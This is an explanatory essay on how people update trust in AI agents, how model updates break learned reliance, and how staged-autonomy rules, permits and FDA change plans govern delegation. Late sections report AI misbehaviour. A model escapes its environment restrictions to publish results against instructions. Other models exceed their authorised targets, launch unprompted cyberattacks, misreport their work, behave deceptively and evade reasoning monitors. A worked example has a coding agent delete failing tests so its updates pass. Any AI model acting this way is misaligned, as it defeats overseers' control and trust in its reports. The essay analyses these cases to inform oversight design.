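*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) compares people's estimates of an assistant's accuracy with what Bayes' rule would prescribe. Its 240 participants did ten rounds each of grammar checking, travel planning and answering questions about pictures, in varying order. They worked with a simulated assistant scripted to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. In each round, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the assistant answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the assistant was to be right next time.

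Participants moved their estimates in the right direction, but only about 0.52 times as far as they should have under Bayes' rule. Other ways of cleaning the data gave ratios of 0.47 to 0.49.

Suppose the traveller thinks her agent gets 60% of trips right, and holds this opinion as firmly as if she had already seen nine trips. Bayes' rule changes her estimate after each new trip by

(outcome − estimate) / (n₀ + t),

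where the outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, n₀ is the nine imagined trips, and t counts the real ones. A success on the first trip should raise her estimate by (1 − 0.6)/10, or 4 points, to 64%. At 0.52 times that rate, it rises by only about 2 points, to 62%. A failure should lower it by 6 points but lowers it by about 3.

Nine successes in a row should raise her estimate to 80%, the threshold for delegating an ordinary trip. If she instead takes only 0.52 of the prescribed step each time, calculated from her current estimate, she needs 26 successes. If she watches the agent plan two trips a month, reaching the threshold takes 13 months instead of four and a half. The figure of 26 is an extrapolation, because Biswas and colleagues followed people for only ten rounds per task.

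Part of the shortfall may be measurement error. The researchers estimated n₀ for each participant by asking what she would believe after one right or one wrong answer. People answer such questions imprecisely, and imprecision in the benchmark tends to make the measured rate too low. This error alone seems unlikely to explain a shortfall of one half, especially since experiments dating back to long before AI assistants have found that people update too little.

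Slow updating is a worse habit when the machine changes. The formula assumes that the agent stays the same, so each new trip moves the estimate less than the one before. By the 91st trip the divisor is 100, and a single outcome can't move the estimate by more than 1 point. After a major update, the traveller should give the old trips less weight and respond more strongly to new ones. Somebody who moves only half as far as the formula says will barely react, whether the new version is better or worse.

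### From one task to the next

Participants also carried their opinions from one task to another. If a participant's estimate at the end of one task was 10 points higher, her estimate at the start of the next was 3 to 4 points higher. Once Biswas and colleagues accounted for the earlier estimate, the assistant's actual accuracy on the earlier task did not help predict the later one.

The researchers treat any carry-over from one task to another as irrational, which seems too strict. Real models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others, which is why Epoch AI can put many benchmarks on a single scale. A user who knows nothing about an agent's grammar can reasonably expect it to be somewhat better if the agent plans travel well. In this experiment, however, the researchers set the three accuracies independently, so the carry-over was misleading. Someone who first used the assistant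 on pictures, where it was 90% accurate, would expect too much of its grammar.

Participants' beliefs about the assistant also largely determined whether they delegated. A belief 30 points higher multiplied the odds of delegating by about 1.8, while 30 points more confidence in their own ability cut the odds by about 37%. Biswas and colleagues conclude that people rely on an AI system mainly according to what they believe about it, not how well it performs. If so, a supplier can greatly improve an agent without changing how much its users delegate.

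### How a low opinion can last

In all three experiments, participants could see how the machine performed in every round, even when they hadn't relied on it. Outside the laboratory, a person who stops using an agent usually stops seeing its results, so her opinion of it doesn't change.

Even somebody who updates perfectly can give up on an agent she should keep using. Suppose a traveller starts with the equivalent of eight successes in ten trips and uses the agent as long as her estimate is at least 80%. The agent actually succeeds on 90% of trips, so she ought to keep using it. But if the first trip fails, her estimate drops to 8/11, or 73%, and she stops.

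To stay at 80% she needs at least four successes for every failure. Each success adds one to her margin and each failure subtracts four, so the margin grows by 0.9 − 4 × 0.1 = 0.5 per trip on average. By a standard result about random walks, the chance that it never falls below zero is 0.5/0.9, or 56%. The other 44% of such travellers eventually abandon an agent that is good enough for them, so they won't find out if an update later raises its success rate to 99%.

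Too high an opinion is easier to correct, because the traveller keeps delegating and so has chances to notice the agent's failures. But if she has stopped checking and the agent begins to overpay for hotels, her opinion can stay too high for just as long.

A traveller who has given up on the agent could still try it now and then. Using the earlier costs for an ordinary trip, delegating at an estimated 73% costs about 129 on average, compared with 100 for booking it herself. She would therefore expect each trial to cost her an extra 29, but if the agent had improved to 99%, she would save an average of 76 on every later trip. She could test it for less by having it plan a trip without letting it pay for anything.

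### When a better version makes the team worse

When people and machines work together, the machine's average success rate matters less than whether people know when to check it. An update can make that knowledge wrong. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, call an update compatible with a user if the new version is right wherever the old one was right and the user had learned to trust it. Such a *backward-compatible update* can fix old mistakes without adding new ones in cases the user no longer checks.

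One supplier may have millions of users, each of whom trusts the system on different cases. Bansal and colleagues therefore also define a compatibility score that doesn't depend on the user:

score = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version got right.

A score of 1 means that the update introduced no new errors.

In their hypothetical example, a doctor uses a system that predicts with 95% accuracy whether patients will have to return to hospital. She has learned to trust it on elderly patients. An update raises its accuracy to 98%, but the new version makes mistakes on the elderly. This could hurt patients. Among 1,000 patients, the old version would make 50 mistakes. If these were all on younger patients, whose cases the doctor checks carefully enough to catch every mistake, none would reach patients. The new version would make only 20 mistakes, but if these were all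 on elderly patients, for whom she accepts the system's predictions without checking, all 20 would reach patients.

The compatibility score in this case is 930/950, or 98%. That is high, but the score doesn't measure whether anyone is still checking for errors, and whether a new error does harm depends on that.

Bansal and colleagues tested the idea with a game in which players judged whether objects were defective, with help from an AI called Marvin. Accepting a right recommendation earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16. Players could instead pay to have the correct answer worked out, for no net gain or loss. Marvin was right 80% of the time, and its mistakes followed a pattern, such as always failing on blue squares. After 75 of the 150 rounds, an update raised its accuracy to 85%.

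A player who knew the old pattern perfectly would earn $3.20 per 100 objects by accepting the 80 good recommendations. If the update moved all of Marvin's mistakes to objects she trusted it on, and she kept accepting its recommendations on them, she would earn only 20 cents, winning 65 × 4 cents and losing 15 × 16 cents. Real players relearned the pattern, so their earnings fell by less. Compared with no update, a compatible update raised teams' scores, but an update that introduced new kinds of error lowered them.

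Ordinary training does little to prevent such errors. Bansal and colleagues trained simple classifiers on 200 examples and again on 5,000, for tasks such as predicting deaths in hospital. The larger set made every classifier more accurate, but the compatibility scores were only 0.40 to 0.76. Starting from 200 examples probably exaggerates the problem, since a poorly trained first version is sometimes right by luck. The researchers raised compatibility by penalizing mistakes during training on cases the old version had got right. They could raise it somewhat with little loss of accuracy, but raising it further made the new version less accurate.

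### Do users notice an update?

People could more easily relearn when to check a system if they could tell that it had changed. Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025), in *What Lies Beneath*, asked 252 people to use face-recognition software to look for matches to old photographs, mostly of American Civil War soldiers. Each person did eight searches, and the researchers secretly chose either a 2017 or a 2021 model for each one. Afterwards, participants judged whether the model was the same as in the previous search.

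Participants in Mohanty and colleagues' study correctly judged whether a model had changed in 48.9% of 1,764 comparisons, which is about chance. They were inclined to report a change whether or not there had been one, doing so 57% of the time when the model had changed and 62% of the time when it hadn't. This is why they were right more often when the model had changed (57%) than when it hadn't (38%).

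The older model returned an average of 378 possible matches and the newer one 20, and participants could see the number of results when they compared searches. However, the photograph usually changed from one search to the next, with seven different ones across the eight searches, so people may have attributed a difference in results to the photograph. The traveller has the same difficulty, since no two of her trips are alike. Participants did rate the newer model as more accurate, so people can apparently sense better results without realising that the system has changed.

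Even people who know about an update may not be able to tell whether it helped. In *Assessing Policy Updates* by Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), 280 people corrected the moves of a software agent that collected coloured balls on a grid. After each of five rounds of corrections, the researchers offered a new version of the agent and warned that updates could make it worse.

One group watched the old and new versions side by side on the board they had just corrected, then chose which to keep. When the new version was worse on average across 18 boards, they correctly kept the old one only 42% of the time. The demonstration showed whether the agent had learned that one board, but people took it as evidence that the agent had improved in general. Because they had given the corrections themselves, they may also have wanted to see an improvement.

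### How people use Claude Code

In February 2026 Anthropic published a study of how people use Claude Code, its coding agent. By default, users must approve each action that could change something, but they can let the agent run without asking. The Decoder reports that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. According to a summary of the study by jc-aiwiki, the share rose to over 40% among users with around 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from about 5% to 9%.

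The summary also reports that the longest one in a thousand stretches of uninterrupted work grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, while the typical stretch stayed at about 45 seconds.

Anthropic concludes that models could handle more autonomy than people give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang". The longest stretches of autonomous work grew smoothly rather than jumping with each new model release, which suggests that people were slowly extending their trust to models that could already do more. Anthropic also cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 can complete, with a 50% success rate, tasks that take humans nearly five hours.

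That comparison is weaker than it looks. METR's five hours measure human working time, not the machine's, so a 45-minute stretch isn't necessarily short. A 50% success rate is also too low for many jobs. To show that people delegate too little, Anthropic would need to know how often the machine would succeed at the tasks people keep for themselves, and how much harm a failure on each would do.

Inside Anthropic, Claude Code's success rate on users' hardest tasks doubled from August to December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. This shows that people can give an agent more freedom and get better results. But the model was improving over those months, so users could equally have been raising their trust to match its capability.

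Some of the rise from 20% to 40% between new and experienced users may come from sceptics leaving rather than from people changing their minds. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the time of publication had averaged about five a day. Those who disliked or distrusted the agent had probably stopped long before reaching 750 sessions.

### Earned trust or habit?

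Rising auto-approval could also mean that people are tired of being asked. In the full text of the study, reposted by The Greek Courier as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic describes a "steady accumulation of trust" but acknowledges that some users may just be changing the default settings to suit themselves.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives more reason to suspect habit. Users accept 93% of permission requests, and Anthropic says constant requests lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. A careless approval could let through actions like those in Anthropic's incident log, which include an agent misreading an instruction and deleting branches of a shared code repository, and an agent trying to alter a live database.

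By itself, though, a 93% approval rate doesn't show that people have stopped paying attention. If 1% of the requests were for something harmful, a perfectly careful user would approve 99%. The approval rate for harmful requests would be much more informative. A company could measure it by adding harmless imitations of dangerous requests and counting how many of them users approve.

Anthropic's later post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that 62% of users had either turned off permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for the tool that runs commands on their computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests turned off. Someone who does this no longer approves individual commands, even those that a new version might handle badly.

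The rise in interruptions is some evidence that users aren't acting purely out of habit, since people who had stopped paying attention would have little reason to interrupt more often. But users who have turned off approval requests can no longer stop the agent by refusing one, so they have to interrupt it instead. The extra interruptions may therefore replace refusals without adding oversight.

Both explanations are probably true of some users. If users are acting on trust, they should grant more freedom on the kinds of task the agent does well and take some back after a bad update. If they are acting out of habit, their settings should stay the same whatever the agent does. Anthropic could test this with data it already holds by comparing settings before and after releases and across kinds of work.

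### Notices, demonstrations and records

Telling people about an update is the easiest remedy, and it gives them a reason to put less weight on old experience. Solomon and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which telling users that a model had been updated could help restore their trust after failures. This is useful if the update fixed the failures, but otherwise it restores trust that the system doesn't deserve. They also cite research from 2020 in which users often kept trusting a system after an update had made it worse.

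Demonstrations helped more in a separate experiment, provided that the researchers picked the right ones. One group saw the old and new agents on the board where their scores differed most, and correctly judged 73% of harmful updates, compared with 42% for the group that saw the familiar board. The first group also ended up with better agents and were somewhat more willing to let the agent play for a cash bonus. Yet the two groups were about equally satisfied with what they saw, so asking users whether a demonstration was helpful is a poor way to choose one.

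A supplier could do the same for a booking agent by running both versions on thousands of old trips and showing users the ones where the results differ. The supplier would be tempted to show only the improvements, but travellers would learn more from the trips that the old version got right and the new one got wrong, which also lower the compatibility score.

Biswas and colleagues suggest that systems display their record on each kind of task and the number of cases behind it. This would address two of their findings, since users wouldn't have to update a running total themselves, and separate totals would make it harder to apply an opinion about fares to visa rules. But they didn't test the idea, and a record of three successes out of three could easily encourage too much trust. The count would also need to restart after each update, or at least mark where the new version begins. Otherwise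 a traveller would see 190 successes in 200 trips and not notice that the last five failures all came in the past week.

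## What rules turn measurements into more or less autonomy?

A traveller who sees that her agent's last five failures all came in the past week still has to decide what to do. If she decides on the day, she may be angry about the latest mistake, or too busy to care. She will probably decide better if she has written down beforehand which results should change what the agent is allowed to do.

Such a rule has six parts. The unit of decision is a kind of task, such as trips that need no visa, not the agent as a whole. The measure might be the share of those trips on which something went wrong, counted after she gets home. The bar for promotion is the result that lets the agent do more on its own, and the trigger for demotion is the result that removes that freedom. A named person authorises each promotion. A date or an event, such as a new model, forces a review even when nothing seems wrong.

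Several groups published schemes of this kind in 2026. Most specify only some of the six parts, and very few include evidence that their rules set the right level of autonomy.

### Choosing the unit

*The Agentic Company OS* (2026), a design for using AI agents throughout a company, sets a separate trust level for each of an agent's skills. At "shadow" the agent only drafts, at "assist" a person approves each draft, at "autonomous-sampled" the agent acts and a person spot-checks some of its work, and at "full" people audit its work afterwards. A sales agent could assess potential customers at "full" while staying at "shadow" for contract terms in the same call. Agents can't edit their own levels, and every change leaves a record. However, the design sets no bar or trigger for moving a skill between levels based on results.

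Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a still smaller unit. The delegator would keep splitting a job until somebody can check each piece, and only then look for agents. Agents would bid for the pieces, and the delegator would verify certificates of their skills and agree with them on monitoring and autonomy before work starts. For the Lisbon trip, one agent might search for fares and another check the visa rules.

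Smaller units also leave less evidence for each one, because each kind of trip needs its own clean record. The traveller should therefore separate two kinds of trip only if she expects the agent's success rate or the harm a failure would cause to differ between them.

### Capability as a ceiling

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), from a group at ExxonMobil, rates an agent's capability from C1 to C5 and the autonomy the company allows it from A1 to A5. Capability sets the agent's maximum autonomy, so a C4 agent can't go above A4. Reviewers then assess the risk at a given autonomy level and choose a lower one if the risk is unacceptable. If the risk is too high even at A1, where a person starts every task, the developers have to redesign the system.

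Zheng and colleagues apply this to two systems already in use. The first finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It can plan and carry out a whole repair (C4), but it works under supervision (A3) because a badly chosen repair can corrupt other data. The second helps engineers who review about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It can carry out analyses by itself (C3) but only gives advice (A2), partly because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well.

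These cases illustrate the method but don't test it, because Zheng and colleagues don't compare the results with those at any other level. Their capability levels also describe kinds of ability, such as planning several steps ahead, rather than success rates. One C4 agent could fail on 1% of tasks and another on 20% of the same tasks, so a company would still need to measure reliability and set a threshold. But separating capability from the allowed level means that a company that builds a reliable way to reverse bad repairs can raise an agent's allowed level even if the agent and its test scores haven't changed, because each failure now does less harm.

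### Deciding on a promotion

*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) gives a formula for promoting an agent to more autonomy. Each skill has its own state machine, a list of states with conditions for moving between them. The agent first watches a professional work. It then writes practice drafts, all of which a supervisor reviews. Next, it writes drafts for real use, which a person approves. In the last state, it acts alone under monitoring.

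The first move needs only a person's permission. Later ones depend on the correction rate ρ, the share of outputs in a fixed window that a person had to correct. An agent moves up if

ρ(now) < ρ(three windows ago), ρ(now) ≤ τ, and a person has authorised the move,

where τ is the highest acceptable correction rate. If the company has a validated automatic scorer, a set share of the outputs must also reach a minimum score. Demotion needs no human decision. The system moves a skill back automatically if its correction rate passes a separate limit, or if its inputs look too different from those it has handled before. To return, the agent has to meet all the promotion conditions again and get a new authorisation.

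The first condition seems to be a mistake. An agent that never needs correcting can't have fewer corrections than it had three windows ago, so it would never move up. An agent that isn't improving, with a steady correction rate of 4% and windows of 50 outputs, would meet the condition by chance about 40% of the time. Most of the rule's usefulness comes from the limit τ.

Weber and Taneja ran a pilot with 40 to 60 prompts per condition, in which one AI model wrote answers and another scored them. Adding material on a professional's methods raised the average score from 0.717 to 0.957. A change of topic lowered it to 0.930, and switching to a different technique restored it. The pilot illustrates how a system might detect and correct a decline, but Weber and Taneja didn't use it to promote or demote anything, so the formula remains untested.

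*Soei* (Khan and K S, 2026) proposes five levels of autonomy for coding agents, from L0, where the agent only suggests code, to L4, where it merges and deploys code unattended. Each level above L0 has an "evidence gate", a set of records the agent must have before it gets that much autonomy. An agent's own statement that it has finished doesn't count as evidence.

Khan and K S used 45 sessions by one developer to measure how far current agents are from meeting these gates. They estimate that 23% of the episodes in which an agent edited code ended with no independent check after the last edit. Of 322 to-do items that the agent marked as complete after editing, only 42% had such a check, while the proposed target for L3 is 95%. The 42% includes any checks that the code failed, because the prototype could detect that a check had run but not its result.

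Khan and K S's scheme demotes an agent automatically when a measure gets worse, for example if a model upgrade makes it hand back unchecked work more often. A team could detect this by running the old and new versions on the same tasks. Khan and K S have measured a starting point, but they haven't yet used the scheme's gates to promote or demote an agent.

### Deciding on a demotion

Microsoft already uses automatic demotion in its cloud network, where agents diagnose and repair faults. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) lists five measures for promotion: success rate, repair time, unnecessary actions, reversed repairs and how often people overrule the agent. All five must stay within limits for a minimum period. If failures for one category of fault pass a limit, the agent drops to a lower level of autonomy for that category only. If failures rise across all categories,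 the whole system can go back to giving advice.

Malik reports that the agents resolve over 90% of well-understood faults without human help, and that fewer than 5% of cases involve an unnecessary repair. His account shows that a company can run such a scheme at scale, but it is weak evidence that the scheme picks the right levels of autonomy, because he works on the network and gives neither the limits nor the number of promotions and demotions.

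Tomašev and colleagues consider when to take a task away from an agent that has already started it. Their triggers include slow progress, overspending, a failed check, an unresponsive agent and a security alert. If the damage is reversible, the system can give the task to another agent automatically. If it is irreversible and serious, the system should stop the work or call a person. If an agent's reputation dropped suddenly, the system would also cancel its permissions, including any it had passed on to other agents. To keep a task from passing back and forth between two barely qualified agents, they suggest waiting periods and smaller adjustments to reputation after each result. They give no numerical limits and report no trial of the design.

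Most of these schemes raise autonomy slowly and reduce it quickly. Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, simulated such a rule on 100 artificial records. At each step they calculated a score equal to 0.5 × trust + 0.3 × stability − 0.2 × risk. The agent gained a level after three readings in a row that were clearly high enough, and lost authority at once if the score fell by more than 0.10 in one step. They compared this with a symmetric rule, which needed three readings to move the agent up or down.

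When the agent's condition worsened suddenly, the fast rule reacted immediately and the symmetric rule reacted two steps later. But when the same decline was spread over 5 to 20 steps, the fast rule almost never reacted. Under the fast rule, an agent whose score fell by 0.09 at every step would never have lost a level. On average, that rule left the agent with too much authority for 16 to 19 of the 20 steps, compared with about 10 for the symmetric rule.

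A demotion rule should react to a score that is too low as well as to a recent drop. Otherwise, the score of a traveller's agent could slip from 99% to 80% over a year without triggering the rule. Artificial records reveal this flaw, which would be easy to miss when reading the rule, but they can't show how often real agents decline slowly.

Even genuine test results may no longer apply after the agent changes. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) gives three possible responses. The company can withdraw important permissions until it has retested the agent, keep only the permissions whose evidence still applies, or keep them all if the old evidence explicitly covers this kind of change.

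Shajari also deals with outdated approvals. Suppose a trading agent gets approval for an order, and the agent's trading limit falls while the order is waiting in a queue. His system numbers each version of the agent's authority and refuses any order approved under an older version. In scripted scenarios with a simulated broker, the system refused such orders. The tests covered one kind of work and don't show whether the trading limits themselves were sensible.

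### Staged permits for driverless cars

Regulators used rules like these before AI companies did. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, which opens the cars to the public. The California Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may carry passengers and charge them.

In 2023 a company that wanted to test a car without a driver had to certify that the car could drive itself within a stated operating domain. It also needed a communication link to the car and a plan for how police and firefighters should deal with the car. To deploy the car, the company had to describe its testing and certify that it considered the car safe for the public. The rules set no maximum crash rate, so the DMV relied heavily on what the company told it.

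In 2025 the DMV proposed a minimum of 50,000 test miles before a company could move up a stage. This would keep out cars with hardly any testing, but the minimum is low. Human drivers have about four police-reportable crashes per million miles, according to the IIHS study. A car that crashed five times as often would still have a 36% chance of driving 50,000 miles without one.

Cruise gained and lost permission within three months. In August 2023, the Public Utilities Commission let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. About a week later, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the DMV had the company halve its fleet. In October, after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, the DMV suspended the company's permits for deployment and for driverless testing. Cruise could still test with a safety driver, two stages below deployment.

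The DMV had no numerical trigger for this and acted on its judgement that the cars posed an unreasonable risk. This let it consider that Cruise had not fully reported the crash, which a limit on the crash rate would have missed. But companies can't tell in advance which risks the regulator will judge unreasonable, and a hesitant regulator can delay deciding. California's restriction on Waymo in November 2026 was narrower, barring the company from freeways but leaving its permission for city streets in place.

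### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must regulate medical software whose makers want to keep retraining it. A significant change to an approved device normally needs a new application. Since December 2022, US law has explicitly allowed a maker to submit a *predetermined change control plan* with the device, and the FDA published its final guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024.

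A plan has three parts. The maker describes the changes it intends to make, such as retraining the software on images from a new scanner. It then explains how it will develop and test each change, including the data, the retraining method and the results the new version must achieve. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together. Once the FDA has approved the plan, the maker can release a new version without applying again, but only if that version stays within the plan and passes the tests.

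An early example is Caption Guidance, software that helps users take ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020 with a plan for future changes, which gave the maker advance permission for later versions. The evidence included a study in which eight nurses who weren't ultrasound specialists took images with the software's help and five cardiologists judged the quality of the images.

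These plans extend permission to new versions but not to new uses. The maker couldn't use one to turn software that helps a nurse into software that diagnoses patients by itself. A company with AI agents could borrow the idea by agreeing, before the next model arrives, on which tests that model must pass to get the old version's permissions.

### A year with a coding agent

*Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (Díaz, Gayoso and colleagues, 2026) describes a software team that sets an agent's autonomy separately for updating dependencies (the outside packages a program relies on) and changing the authentication module (which checks who is logging in). After a quarter, the team gives the agent more freedom with dependencies and keeps its restrictions on authentication. The paper is conceptual and gives no figures for this example, so the figures here are invented.

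| | Dependency updates | Authentication changes |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of approving one change | 20 | 200 |
| Cost of a failure that gets through | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Skipping approval pays if the failure rate is below | 2% | 0.2% |
| Changes per month | 60 | 4 |
| Bar for promotion | At most 1 failure in 236 | No failures in 1,497 |
| Trigger for demotion | 2 failures within 30 changes | None while a person approves every change |
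| Who authorises promotion | Engineering lead | Head of security |
| Review | Every quarter and at every new model | Every quarter and at every new model |

The failure rates are based on the assumption that a person who approves a change would catch any failure. Meeting either bar gives the usual 95% confidence that the true rate is below the limit. The team counts a failure when an engineer rejects a change that the agent marked as ready, or when someone has to undo one later. Rejected changes count because nobody will be there to reject them after a promotion.

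From January to April, engineers approve every change the agent makes. The agent completes its 236 dependency updates with one failure, and the engineering lead lets it merge them by itself from May. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.5% had about a 67% chance of passing this test, and one at 2% had about a 5% chance. In the same months, two of the agent's 16 authentication changes contain serious mistakes. At four changes a month, the agent would need 31 years without a failure to reach the bar for authentication changes, so the head of security keeps approving them.

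From May to August, the agent merges 240 updates, and an engineer reads one in five. The team has to undo one of them.

In September the supplier replaces the model. Under the rule, the agent needs human approval again until it has redone the 236 old updates in a copy of the system, which takes a night. The new version gets them all right, including the one the old version got wrong, so the lead lets it resume working without approval. But only six of the old updates had caused an automatic test to fail, so the result is weak evidence of how the new version responds to a failed test.

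In October, a major release of one package makes many tests fail. An engineer reviewing her sample of updates finds that the agent deleted a failing test so that the update would seem to pass. She searches the log and finds that it did the same thing 11 updates earlier. Because that makes two failures within 30 changes, the agent's updates require human approval again from that day.

Even a strict demotion trigger can be very slow to act when the team checks few updates. If the new version fails on 5% of updates and the team notices every failure, the trigger fires after about 46 updates on average, or three weeks. If the team notices only the failures in its one-in-five sample, the trigger fires after almost 500 updates, or more than eight months.

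In November the team removes the agent's permission to change test files and writes 60 practice updates in which a test fails. By the end of December, the agent has done about 120 of the 236 live updates it needs for a second promotion, so it can't merge updates on its own again before the end of February.

### Gaming, delay and waste

Once a promotion depends on a number, people and agents may find ways to improve the number without improving the work. The coding agent did this when it deleted the tests. Tomašev and colleagues note that an agent could also build a good reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. A team that wants its agent promoted might likewise give it the easiest updates. Choosing the test cases at random from all the team's work can prevent this.

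A low correction rate could also mean that the reviewer has stopped reading. Weber and Taneja acknowledge this and recommend occasionally planting known faults. If an engineer catches only half of the planted faults, a correction rate of 2% suggests a true failure rate of about 4%, twice the team's limit. None of these precautions would have given warning of the deleted tests, so whoever authorises a promotion should read some of the agent's work as well as its score.

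Reviews can also lag behind releases. If a supplier replaces its model every six weeks, a quarterly review comes after about two new versions. Tying the review to each release solves this only if the team knows about the release, so the contract should require notice or let the team stay on a fixed version. Agreeing on the tests in advance, as the FDA does, shortens the delay from a round of meetings to a night of testing, but prepared tests may miss whatever is new about the next month's work.

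Rare failures are harder to deal with, because a team that makes four authentication changes a month will never have enough of them to measure a very low failure rate. Reducing the damage from each failure might help. If the team first released each change to 1% of its users and could switch it off immediately, a failure might cost 5,000 instead of 100,000. Skipping approval would then be worthwhile at any failure rate below 4%, and 74 clean changes, or about a year and a half of work, would be enough evidence. The agent has made two mistakes in 16 changes, so it would still need approval for now. Switching off a change can't undo some failures, such as leaked passwords, so a person should go on approving any change that could cause one.

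A quick demotion rule will sometimes demote a good agent because of bad luck. An agent that fails on only 0.5% of dependency updates has about a 24% chance of triggering a demotion at least once in eight months. Each false alarm leads to 236 unnecessary approvals, at a net cost to the team of about 3,500. Overlooking a version that fails on 5% costs 1,800 a month more than approving every update would, so a false alarm costs about as much as overlooking a bad version for two months.

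In the simulation by Shihab and colleagues, the fast rule began to restore authority after about 11 steps and the symmetric rule after about 17. But these figures cover only the first increase in authority, and the symmetric rule may have taken less away to begin with. Investigating each demotion is a better way to limit the waste. If both failures came from a faulty package, and an engineer would also have missed the fault, the lead could restore the agent's freedom early and record why. Weber and Taneja's rule wouldn't allow this, because it makes every demoted agent qualify again from the start.

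How quickly an agent is demoted should depend on how burdensome a failure is compared with an approval. A failed dependency update is as burdensome as 50 approvals, so it makes sense to wait for a second failure before demoting the agent. A failed authentication change is as burdensome as 500 approvals, so if the agent ever earns the right to make these changes alone, it should lose that right after one serious mistake.

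## Why might a more capable system still be refused a task?

An agent can succeed more often after an update and still be a worse choice for the task, because its remaining failures can be more expensive. Suppose the traveller's old agent succeeded on 95% of ordinary trips, and each failure cost her 400. The new version succeeds on 97%. It makes the old kind of mistake on 2% of trips, but on the other 1% it carries on when it should have stopped to ask, and commits her to something that costs 8,000. Including 20 for instructing the agent and checking its work, the average cost of delegating a trip rises from 40 to 108. Booking it herself costs 100, so she should go back to booking trips herself.

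A payment card that declines large charges may be a better remedy. If it kept the loss from each unauthorised purchase to 500, delegating would cost her only 33 on average. She could then safely give the agent the job, even though it would behave no better.

### Better at the work, worse at staying within limits

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a problem OpenAI had that year with an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. The company gave some staff monitored access to the model and then saw behaviour that its tests had missed. In one case, the model had instructions to share its results only inside the company, but the benchmark it was working on came with instructions to publish them. The model spent an hour getting past the restrictions on its environment and then published the results. Earlier models had given up at that step,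 which had protected OpenAI even though nobody had planned it as a safeguard.

OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from the incidents. It trained the model to retain its instructions during long sessions, and added a monitor that reviews a whole session and can pause it. A monitor that checks one action at a time can miss a series of steps that each seem acceptable but together produce a result the user would never have approved.

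OpenAI then replayed a small set of the earlier cases. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and the company judged the ones they missed to be minor. It restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards. The replay is weak evidence about new kinds of failure, because it used cases OpenAI already knew about. But the episode shows that a developer can lift a refusal of this kind without making the model less capable.

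More capable models sometimes behave better. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a repository of AI models, OpenAI wrote a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. Fast Company Middle East reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48.2% of cases without its usual safeguards, and that the more capable GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in which Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour.

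In the UK AI Security Institute's simulations, however, GPT-6 Astra carried out unprompted cyberattacks significantly more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5, according to AFP's *OpenAI Cancels Release Of Newest Model Due To Safety Concerns* (2026). Part of the increase may be due to capability, since a weaker model's failed attacks don't add to the count, but that wouldn't make it less worrying for anyone deciding what to let Astra do. OpenAI's score of zero comes from one test, which the company wrote itself, and even 100 cases without a failure would be compatible with a true failure rate of 3%.

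### From GPT-6.1 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had improved in some respects but "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and authorisation, or on how it reported its work to users. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, which relays a *Wall Street Journal* report, says the model sometimes carried on without asking permission and used outside tools when that was unsafe, and that it misreported what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) adds that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor.

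Mint describes a trade-off between making a model persistent and keeping it from doing unsafe or unauthorised things. The example of the long-running model suggests why, since an agent that keeps trying to get past obstacles will sometimes try to get past one that somebody put there on purpose.

Seven weeks later, on 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) says the company had scrapped the earlier version to establish stronger safeguards. Before announcing that decision, OpenAI had also paused training of its most capable models because a different model, in a training run that should have been offline, had reached a public chatbot. A monitor raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about two and a half more hours. OpenAI resumed training after cutting off the models' internet access.

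It is harder to say how the model itself had changed. OpenAI released it with a safety report, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). The passages quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* compare the new model with GPT-6 Astra, released in September, rather than with the version OpenAI had shelved. GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, meaning how far a model acts as its users and developers intend. However, it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

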